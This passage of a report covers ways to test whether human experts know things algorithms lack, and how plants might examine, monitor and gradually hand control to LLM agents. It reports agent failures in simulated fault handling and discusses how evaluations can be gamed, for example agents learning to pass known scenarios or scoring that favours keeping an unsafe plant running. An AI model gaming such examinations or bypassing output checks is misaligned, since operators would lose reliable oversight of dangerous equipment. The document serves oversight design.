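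If the experts know nothing beyond the features, the real dataset is one more random arrangement and should beat the swapped ones about half the time. If almost no swapped dataset does as well as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the experts' success.

Suppose a doctor sees two patients with identical features, admits the one who turns out to be seriously ill and sends the healthy one home. Swapping those decisions would create two errors. If the doctor had instead admitted the healthy patient and sent the ill one home, swapping would remove two errors. When the doctor treats both patients alike, or both turn out the same, swapping doesn't change the number of errors.

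For yes-or-no predictions, then, only pairs that differ in both prediction and outcome are informative. If there are *n* such pairs and the expert gets *k* of them the wrong way round, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* pairs out of *n*. The answer stays the same if a missed illness is much worse than a needless admission, because each informative swap adds or removes one of each.

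### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit them. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

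The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow doctors to send home patients who score 0 or 1.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
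| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is much more accurate than the doctors, making about 21 mistakes per 100 patients compared with their 45 or so. But few hospitals would want it, because 11 of those mistakes send home someone who has an adverse outcome, and the doctors average less than one such mistake per 100 patients. The rule that admits everyone who scores above 0 is a fairer comparison because it catches the same share of adverse outcomes as the doctors, and it is about as accurate as they are.

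The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine features. Swapping the doctors' decisions increased the error in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. If the doctors had been guessing within pairs, the chance of getting 2 or fewer of those 44 wrong would be about 6 in 100 billion. The doctors were almost certainly using information outside the nine features. For example, they may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but do not count towards the score.

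This result applies only to the nine features. A prescription for blood thinners may well be elsewhere in the hospital's files, where a better algorithm could use it. The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient sent home cannot have an urgent hospital procedure, and the study counted only return visits to the same health system, so some wrong discharges may look right. Alur and colleagues consider this problem small, partly because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decides on the procedure. The problem could still account for some of the 42 pairs.

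### How a less accurate expert can know more

A simulation by Alur and colleagues removes the complication of doctors who prefer one kind of mistake to another. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise,

where the algorithm sees only *X* and the expert sees both *X* and *U*. The algorithm makes the best possible prediction from *X*. The expert uses a crude rule that adds up the signs of *X* and *U*, counting each as +1 or −1 whatever its size, and some random noise creeps in as well.

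The expert's average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. The best straight-line correction reduces it only to 1.92. The expert uses little of the information in *X* but has a little information about *U*, which the algorithm cannot get. ExpertTest detected this extra information in 94% of simulated datasets of 1,000 cases. When the researchers also matched cases on *U*, so that the expert no longer had an advantage, the test gave a positive result only 3% of the time.

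Comparing an agent's average performance with its operators' cannot show whether the operators have knowledge the agent lacks, because the agent can make up for that lack by using the recorded data better.

### Cases that look alike to a whole class of models

Identical cases become scarce as the number of features grows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up on the same hospital data, found that the nine features divided 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a few people. With groups this small, a researcher can show that doctors on average know something the data doesn't record, but can hardly tell which patients that knowledge applies to.

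Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proposed looser groups. They start with a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels of questions. A group *S* is indistinguishable to that class if every model *f* in it satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number and the covariance measures how far predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. Within such a group, no model in the class is much use for telling who will have the outcome. If an expert's predictions still go with the outcomes there, the expert can improve on all of those models. A straight-line formula based on the expert's prediction then has a lower average squared error than the best model, by at least

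4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ | X in S)² − 2α.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms were about equally good at diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight algorithms reported the condition in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). Among these, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who did not have it, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did.

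The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the algorithms and could not examine the patients, so their advantage came from information in the data that the algorithms had not learned to use. Matching cases more loosely can therefore reveal a gap in an agent's judgment without showing that the records lack anything, while exact matching isolates knowledge that the recorded features do not contain. The answers treated as correct were the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so a habit that radiologists share could count as knowledge.

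*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used trees with up to three levels to reduce the 669 groups of bleeding patients to seven. The doctors' decisions still carried extra information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

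The seven groups also allow a hospital to consult doctors selectively. One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated the remaining 86% of decisions. It cut needless admissions from 77% to 54% of patients without an adverse outcome, and caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes. The policy shows where a doctor's opinion adds most, but it is probably not safe enough to adopt because it falls short of the 99% expected under guidelines.

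### When the expert's action changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues name as an important limitation. In a plant, the assumption fails whenever operators prevent a failure they predicted. Suppose two pumps have identical readings, but one has a damaged bearing that the operator can hear. The operator stops that pump and leaves the other running. Neither fails, so swapping the two decisions does not change the measured error, and the pair provides no evidence of the operator's skill. Similarly, the pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma because patients with asthma had received good care.

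*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to actions, using records of student advisers at Georgia State University. An algorithm alerted the advisers to students at risk, and they learned more by talking to the students. One student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

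An action is expertly targeted only if it helps, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information made the action more effective. Schechtman and colleagues proved that records of features, actions and outcomes can never establish this on their own. Ineffective advice given to students who would have done well anyway can produce the same records as advice that helps everyone equally.

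Among students matched on recorded features, 5 of 20 kinds of intervention were related to later grades or to staying enrolled. Three of the five, including advice about problems in progressing towards a degree, were associated with worse grades. The advice may have done harm, or the advisers may have recognised students who were already in trouble. The advisers' written comments support the second explanation, since they mention personal circumstances and money problems missing from the algorithm's data. The test has little power to detect expertise in rare interventions, because few swaps can change the result. Emergency shutdowns are rare, so a plant's action log is poorly suited to this test.

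### A forecast and an inspection

An operator can make a forecast without acting on it, and a mechanic can check whether it was right. The version of the test proposed below for industrial plants uses invented figures.

On each round, the operator forecasts whether a mechanic who opened each pump today would find a damaged bearing. The software saves the forecast with all the readings and documents available to the agent just before the operator did anything. Within a day or two, a mechanic opens selected pumps and grades the bearings against a written standard. The mechanic has not seen the forecast, because someone who knew that the operator was worried might look harder for damage.

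The operator can stop a pump at any time. In an emergency, the operator acts first and records the forecast afterwards, but before the inspection. Stopping a pump does not repair its bearing, so when the operator averts an accident, the forecast still counts as correct in the data.

Engineers can save inspections by opening only pairs of pumps of the same type that have matching readings but opposite forecasts. This does not bias the test as long as nobody knows the condition of the bearings when choosing the pairs. Suppose that 2% of the bearings are damaged, that the readings do not indicate which, and that the operator flags 80% of the damaged ones and 2% of the others. Engineers would then need about 27 pairs with opposite forecasts to get 12 informative pairs, compared with about 390 pairs if they ignored the forecasts when choosing.

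If the operator picks the damaged bearing in 10 of those 12 pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 1.9%.

This is fairly good evidence that the operator knows something the readings don't contain. The test doesn't identify the cue, but an interviewer can ask the operator about the ten recent pumps. If the operator mentions a sound, the company can install microphones and repeat the test with the sound among the matched features. If the operator's advantage then disappears over a similar number of pairs, the microphones have probably captured the cue.

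The same method could work when an operator smells gas, if a technician checks the seal with a portable detector soon afterwards. The method cannot test judgments that leave nothing to inspect, such as a decision to clear a unit because a job seems to be going wrong.

### What a negative result does not show

A negative result is weak evidence that operators have no extra knowledge, especially when there are few informative pairs. With four, even a perfect score would occur by chance 1 time in 16, so it cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. In the hospital study, the first 100 pairs gave 5 swaps that increased error and 1 that reduced it, for a p-value of 0.061. That result was not significant, but the evidence of extra knowledge was unmistakable with 1,000 pairs.

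Alur and colleagues also simulated how many cases the test needs, using only informative pairs. With 200 cases and 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to succeed in 80% of trials. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, about 60% was enough.

A plant would also learn only about the question it asked. Operators who cannot predict bearing damage may still know which pump must never stop during a start-up. If a danger does not arise during the trial, nobody can show that they would recognise it.

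Large numbers of features are a harder problem for the test than small samples. If engineers sort each of 50 readings into low, normal and high, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible combinations (3⁵⁰), so exact matches may be almost impossible to find. Looser matching can produce false positives. Two pumps might count as a match although one vibrates slightly more, and an operator who noticed the difference on the screen would appear to have unrecorded knowledge. In another simulation by Alur and colleagues, the expert knew nothing beyond three recorded features. When the test paired up all 500 cases, including poor matches, it wrongly detected extra knowledge every time.

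One way around this is to match pumps on the agent's estimate of risk instead of the separate readings. In the hospital data, matching patients on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score alone gave 36 swaps that increased error and 3 that reduced it, out of 1,000 pairs. In a plant, this version tests whether operators know something that the agent is not using. It cannot show whether the records lack that information or the agent has failed to learn it, but either is a reason to keep asking the operators.

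### Whether the extra knowledge would change a decision

Even a clear positive result does not show that the knowledge is worth having. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure its worth as the best average payoff achievable using both the human's and the machine's decisions, minus the best achievable using the machine's alone. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that this difference is zero if the human's information never changes which action is best.

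Suppose the readings put the chance of a damaged bearing at 4%. An operator's forecast of damage, which comes on 10% of rounds, raises it to 31%, and a forecast of no damage lowers it to 1%. If missing a damaged bearing is *C* times as bad as a needless inspection, the plant should inspect when the chance of damage is above

1 / (1 + C).

If *C* is 9, the threshold is 10%. The agent alone would leave the pump running, but the operator's forecast of damage would lead to an inspection, so the operator's knowledge is useful. If *C* is 199, the threshold is 0.5%. The plant should then inspect the pump regardless of the operator's forecast, so the operator's knowledge doesn't help with this decision.

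Shah and colleagues found this effect with five radiologists and a chest X-ray model. When a false alarm was considered as bad as a missed disease, a radiologist's opinion tended to be most valuable for the decision in the cases where it most improved the model's prediction. When a false alarm was considered five times as bad, the opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 97.4% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most.

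The value of the operator's forecasts also depends on how many pumps the plant can inspect. If *C* is 199 but the mechanics can open only ten pumps a week, they cannot inspect them all, and the forecasts become useful again for choosing which ten to open.

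## Simulator examinations and trial running without control

A test based on forecasts and inspections can show that operators have extra knowledge about one kind of fault, such as a damaged bearing. Before a plant gives an agent control, it needs evidence about many kinds of fault, including some that nobody there has seen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same problem with human operators, because it has to judge whether they could run a reactor in an emergency that will probably never happen during their careers.

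### How a reactor operator earns a licence

Applicants need several years of related experience and extensive training before they take the examination, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes a written paper of 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test that combines a plant walk-through with a performance on the plant's simulator. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more questions and take a harder operating test. Excelsior's *How to Obtain a Senior Reactor Operator License* (2022), a university presentation, adds that training includes 520 hours on shift under the supervision of licensed operators.

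| Part | What it mainly tests | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | Codified knowledge of reactor physics, systems and procedures | Unpublished questions about the plant, in several wordings |
| Simulator scenarios | Recognising faults, acting in time and working in a crew | Simulated faults on a running clock, with people playing the crew |
| Plant walk-through | Applying procedures to the actual equipment | Harmless changes to real equipment, to see what the agent infers from the readings |
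| Supervised shifts | Local peculiarities and the crew's unwritten habits | Silent running, then limited control |

For the walk-through, a technician could close an idle line's hand valve, which has no position sensor. The agent would have to work out from the flow and pressure that its description of the plant was no longer correct.

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* has several rules that would suit a test for agents. At most three quarters of the written questions may come from an existing bank, and examiners may not repeat a simulator scenario on a later day. Some equipment may be out of service at the start, but not in a way that hints at the coming fault. A critical task also needs a clear limit. "Start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi" is inadequate because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied.

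Supervised shifts give trainees little experience of danger. If a dangerous state arises once a year on average, the chance of meeting one in 520 hours is only

1 − e^(−520/8,760) ≈ 6%.

Examiners can accept this partly because applicants have many abilities that no question covers, such as smelling smoke or hearing the worry in a colleague's voice. An agent could earn the same marks without these abilities, so its marks are weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations the examination doesn't cover.

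### Correct answers that do not survive rewording

The written test is the easiest part of an examination to give a language model, and its results are the easiest to misread. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used 2,667 multiple-choice questions from IBM researchers about which sensor readings go with which equipment failures. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,133 of the questions and tested it on the other 534. They then altered the test questions by rewording them, shuffling and relabelling the options, and adding stronger wrong answers.

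| Method | Original test | Simpler alterations | More complex alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Search program without a language model | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

The fine-tuned model would have passed the original test at the NRC's 80% pass mark but failed both altered versions badly. The search program, which only compared each option with similar training questions, got almost three quarters of the original questions right. Much of the original test could therefore be answered by matching options to earlier questions.

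Some of the fall occurred because the altered versions were harder, as they could have more than one correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may cope better. An examiner can check this with little effort by asking every question in several forms and giving credit only when the agent answers them all correctly.

### Agents that handle simulated faults

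Simulator tests of language-model agents began with simple tasks. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated unit that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. A pipe clogged, and the agent had to raise the pump's power while opening and closing the right valves. It took all 15 expected actions when the prompt described the unit in prose, but only 12 when the prompt contained the simulation code, and the three it missed all concerned the pump. If the agent ran out of attempts to satisfy the checking script, the program sent the agent's last proposal to the simulated plant anyway, which would be unacceptable on real equipment.

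*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on five faults in a mixing unit and three in a chemical reactor, with ten attempts per fault for each model. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 attempts with the mixing unit and 28 of 30 with the reactor. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 and 23 of 30, including only 4 of 10 when the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. Both models received the diagnosis from other software, so the test did not measure their ability to recognise what was wrong.

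*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. Each of its 20 scenarios has up to three faults, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and lost cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The agents could start spare pumps, reduce the feed or change setpoints, but could not bypass the plant's separate safety functions.

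*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an external program check every proposal before it reaches the equipment. The *OperAItor* experiment compared several ways of checking. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped in.

| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
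|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| The same model reviews the proposal | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Even these small models prevented most of the stops, often by starting a spare pump. The checks made little difference to the three more capable models. Fixed rules helped Llama a great deal, but they came with extra guidance that may explain part of the gain. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

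Some failures came from treating one reading in isolation. In a related set of runs, GPT-5 nano responded to the leaking drum by lowering its target level, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when nobody intervened.

The test was also easier than a real plant would be because it paused the simulated process while the agent generated each decision. A failed reflux pump stops this plant in about seven minutes. In a separate trial, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that fault, which would leave the agent about five minutes to respond. The slowest combination of model and check averaged 405 seconds per decision, so without the pause its answer would probably have come too late. GPT-5 nano without a check took about 8 seconds.

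The other simplification is that the scoring counts every plant stop as a failure. In the four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within safe limits. The right response there was to call for help or shut down in good order. An examination in safety judgment should give full marks for that, or developers will choose agents that keep the plant running even when it is unsafe.

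Language models may also do better at supervising a conventional controller than at replacing it. Damarla and Zhu cite a 2026 experiment in which a model was much better at tuning a water tank's controller than at controlling the tank directly.

### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers build a simulator from equations, drawings, procedures and a list of possible faults, and developers often train or instruct the agent with the same material. Suppose flammable vapour sometimes collects above one drain, and operators recognise it only by smell. If nobody has written this down, neither the simulator nor the agent's training or instructions will include it, so an agent that ignores the drain will still get full marks in the examination.

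In the *OperAItor* experiment, the simulation that checked the agents' proposals was an exact copy of the simulated plant. This made the comparison of the checks fair, but a real plant always differs from its model. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled.

A little arithmetic shows why more practice on the simulator can't fix this. Let *c* be the share of dangerous situations that the simulator covers. If the agent fails in a share *p* of those and a share *q* of the rest, its overall failure rate is

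*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

With invented values of *c* = 95%, *p* = 1% and *q* = 60%, the rate is 0.95% + 3% = 3.95%. Perfecting the agent on the simulator removes only the 0.95%, and the 3% never appears in its examination results.

In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to move control rods in a simulated reactor. With 1,000 training examples, the model brought the power within 1% of the target in 6% of runs, and with 100,000 examples it did so in 92%. However, they state that this does not address abnormal operation or faulty sensors.

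### Scenarios from experienced operators

Operators can supply situations that the simulator's designers never thought of. Under the NRC standards, examination writers should use reports of real events from the plant and the wider industry. They should also look for actions that risk analysts assume people will almost always perform correctly. These actions make certain accidents so unlikely that they are no longer listed as major risks. Looking for such actions is a good way to find averted accidents, because an agent that lacked the skill to perform them would bring those risks back.

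A plant could collect more material by interviewing operators about real incidents, as researchers did with neonatal nurses. It could then build each scenario around a plausible misjudgment, as Joo and Kim did for their air-handling plant. A person playing the field operator could supply cues the simulator does not calculate.

One useful design would run the same scenario three times with identical readings. In the first run, the field operator reports a smell of solvent at a pump seal; in the second, the operator reports that everything looks normal; and in the third, nobody reports anything and the agent must decide whether to send someone to look. An agent that acts the same way in all three is not using the reports, even if its action looks sensible in any one of them.

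The people who write these scenarios should keep some of them from the developers, or the agent may learn to pass those particular scenarios. The writers should include people from more than one crew, since a crew can share a bad habit. Even then, the scenarios will contain only what the writers can describe. A scenario that describes a smell in writing can test whether the agent uses the report, but in a real plant somebody must first notice the smell and report it.

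### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent handles *n* independent scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Scenarios without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
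|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini's ten successes out of ten with the stuck cooling valve are therefore compatible with failing a quarter of the time. Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often dangerous states occur. If a plant enters one a year, that rate means an average of one failure per century at a single plant, or one every two years across 50 such plants.

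The scenarios also have to be independent. An engineer can produce 300 scenarios by varying the temperature and timing of ten basic faults, but if the agent passes or fails all the variations of a fault together, the 300 scenarios provide little more evidence than ten would. The calculation also applies only to the kinds of situation that the scenarios represent, so it cannot put a limit on *q*, the failure rate in situations that nobody included.

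### Silent running

In silent running, the agent receives live data and makes recommendations, while people keep control of the plant. This exposes the agent to problems that a simulator may lack, such as badly calibrated sensors, half-finished repairs and out-of-date drawings. Staff can also soon measure some errors accurately, such as how often the agent would stop equipment unnecessarily, because an agent that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces 288 a day.

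The software has to store each of the agent's recommendations before the operator acts. Otherwise the agent may detect that a valve has started to close and then recommend closing it, which would look like good judgment.

Operators' actions also hide what the agent's actions would have caused. If the agent recommends running a pump and the operator stops it, nobody learns whether the pump would have failed. Similarly, good care concealed the danger of asthma in pneumonia patients.

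Silent running also fails to show how small errors build up, because the operators' actions keep resetting them. Suppose an agent would raise a reactor's temperature by 0.2 °C every hour when the operators would hold it steady. During silent running, each recommendation starts from the temperature the operators have maintained, so the agent never appears to be more than 0.2 °C out. If the agent controlled the reactor, the temperature would be 4.8 °C too high after a day.

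Dangerous states are also rare. If one arises at random once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in a trial of *t* years is e^(−*t*), which is 37% for one year and 5% for three. Even if the state does occur and the agent responds correctly, one success in one attempt is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the formula above.

Companies could pool trials from similar plants. Fifty plants would meet about 50 such states in a year, enough to detect a serious weakness that the agent has everywhere. But each plant would provide only about one test of what the agent knows about that plant's peculiarities.

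### Asking operators about disagreements

Disagreements between the agent and the operators are the most informative part of a silent trial. If they disagree on 2% of 288 daily recommendations, experienced staff could review the roughly six cases each day. Reviewers should see the readings and both actions without knowing which action was the agent's, then say which they prefer and what else they would want to know.

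Afterwards, the operator who was on shift can explain the choice, which helps show whether the records lacked the reason or the agent failed to use it. If the operator can't give a reason but is repeatedly right, ExpertTest is one way to check whether that is more than luck.

Cases where the agent and the crew agree need checking too, because both may be wrong. A crew that habitually walks towards leaks would approve of an agent that sends people there. Reviewers from another plant could look at a small random sample of these cases, plus every case in which the agent and the crew both ignored an alarm. Where possible, an inspection rather than a vote should determine whether they were right.

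### Handing over control in stages

Running an agent without control cannot show what happens when its actions affect the next readings, so a plant eventually has to let it act. The agents at the distillation column in Yokkaichi and the Chinese data centre were both given control gradually.

The order of the stages should depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. An agent might begin by controlling one setpoint within a narrow range while an operator watches, and gain more setpoints only after meeting targets that the plant fixed in advance. Starting up after an emergency shutdown or opening a line that contains toxic gas would come last, if at all. Success at one stage is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the next if the dangers differ.

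Human operators also have to pass more than once. A reactor operator's licence is valid only at the plant where the operator trained and expires after six years, and the NRC requires an operating test every year. An agent can change much faster than a person. An agent with a new version of its language model is closer to a new applicant than to an experienced operator, so it should repeat the examination and at least part of the silent trial. It should do the same when the plant replaces a sensor or reroutes a pipe that it relies on.

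Operators also need practice, because they have to take over when the agent fails. The American Nuclear Society's standard for training simulators, ANS (2018), notes that reactors now run so steadily that operators get less real experience than they used to, which makes simulators more important. An agent that handles routine disturbances would reduce that experience further. It would also leave fewer human decisions for a later agent to learn from.

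### What regulators and standards ask for in 2026

Process plants normally have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down at fixed limits, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Standards writers have been wary of AI in that role. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at the three highest of its four safety levels. The warning from CISA and its partners against letting language models make safety decisions has no legal force.

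The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. They must also identify gaps in their data that would prevent compliance. This requirement comes closest to a legal duty to look for missing operator knowledge, but the Act does not specify how to find a gap that leaves no trace in the data. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

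In the United States, the NRC licenses individuals, who must pass a medical examination, so an agent cannot hold an operator's licence. However, the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision of the operator-licence rules alongside new rules for advanced reactors and microreactors. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed broad reforms that would make its requirements more flexible and more performance-based.

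Guidance for the new advanced-reactor rules, the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, notes that current examinations are based largely on jobs at existing reactors. Supervising an agent would be a different job, and the examination for it would have to test whether a person can tell when the agent is wrong, including when every reading on the screen supports the agent's judgment.
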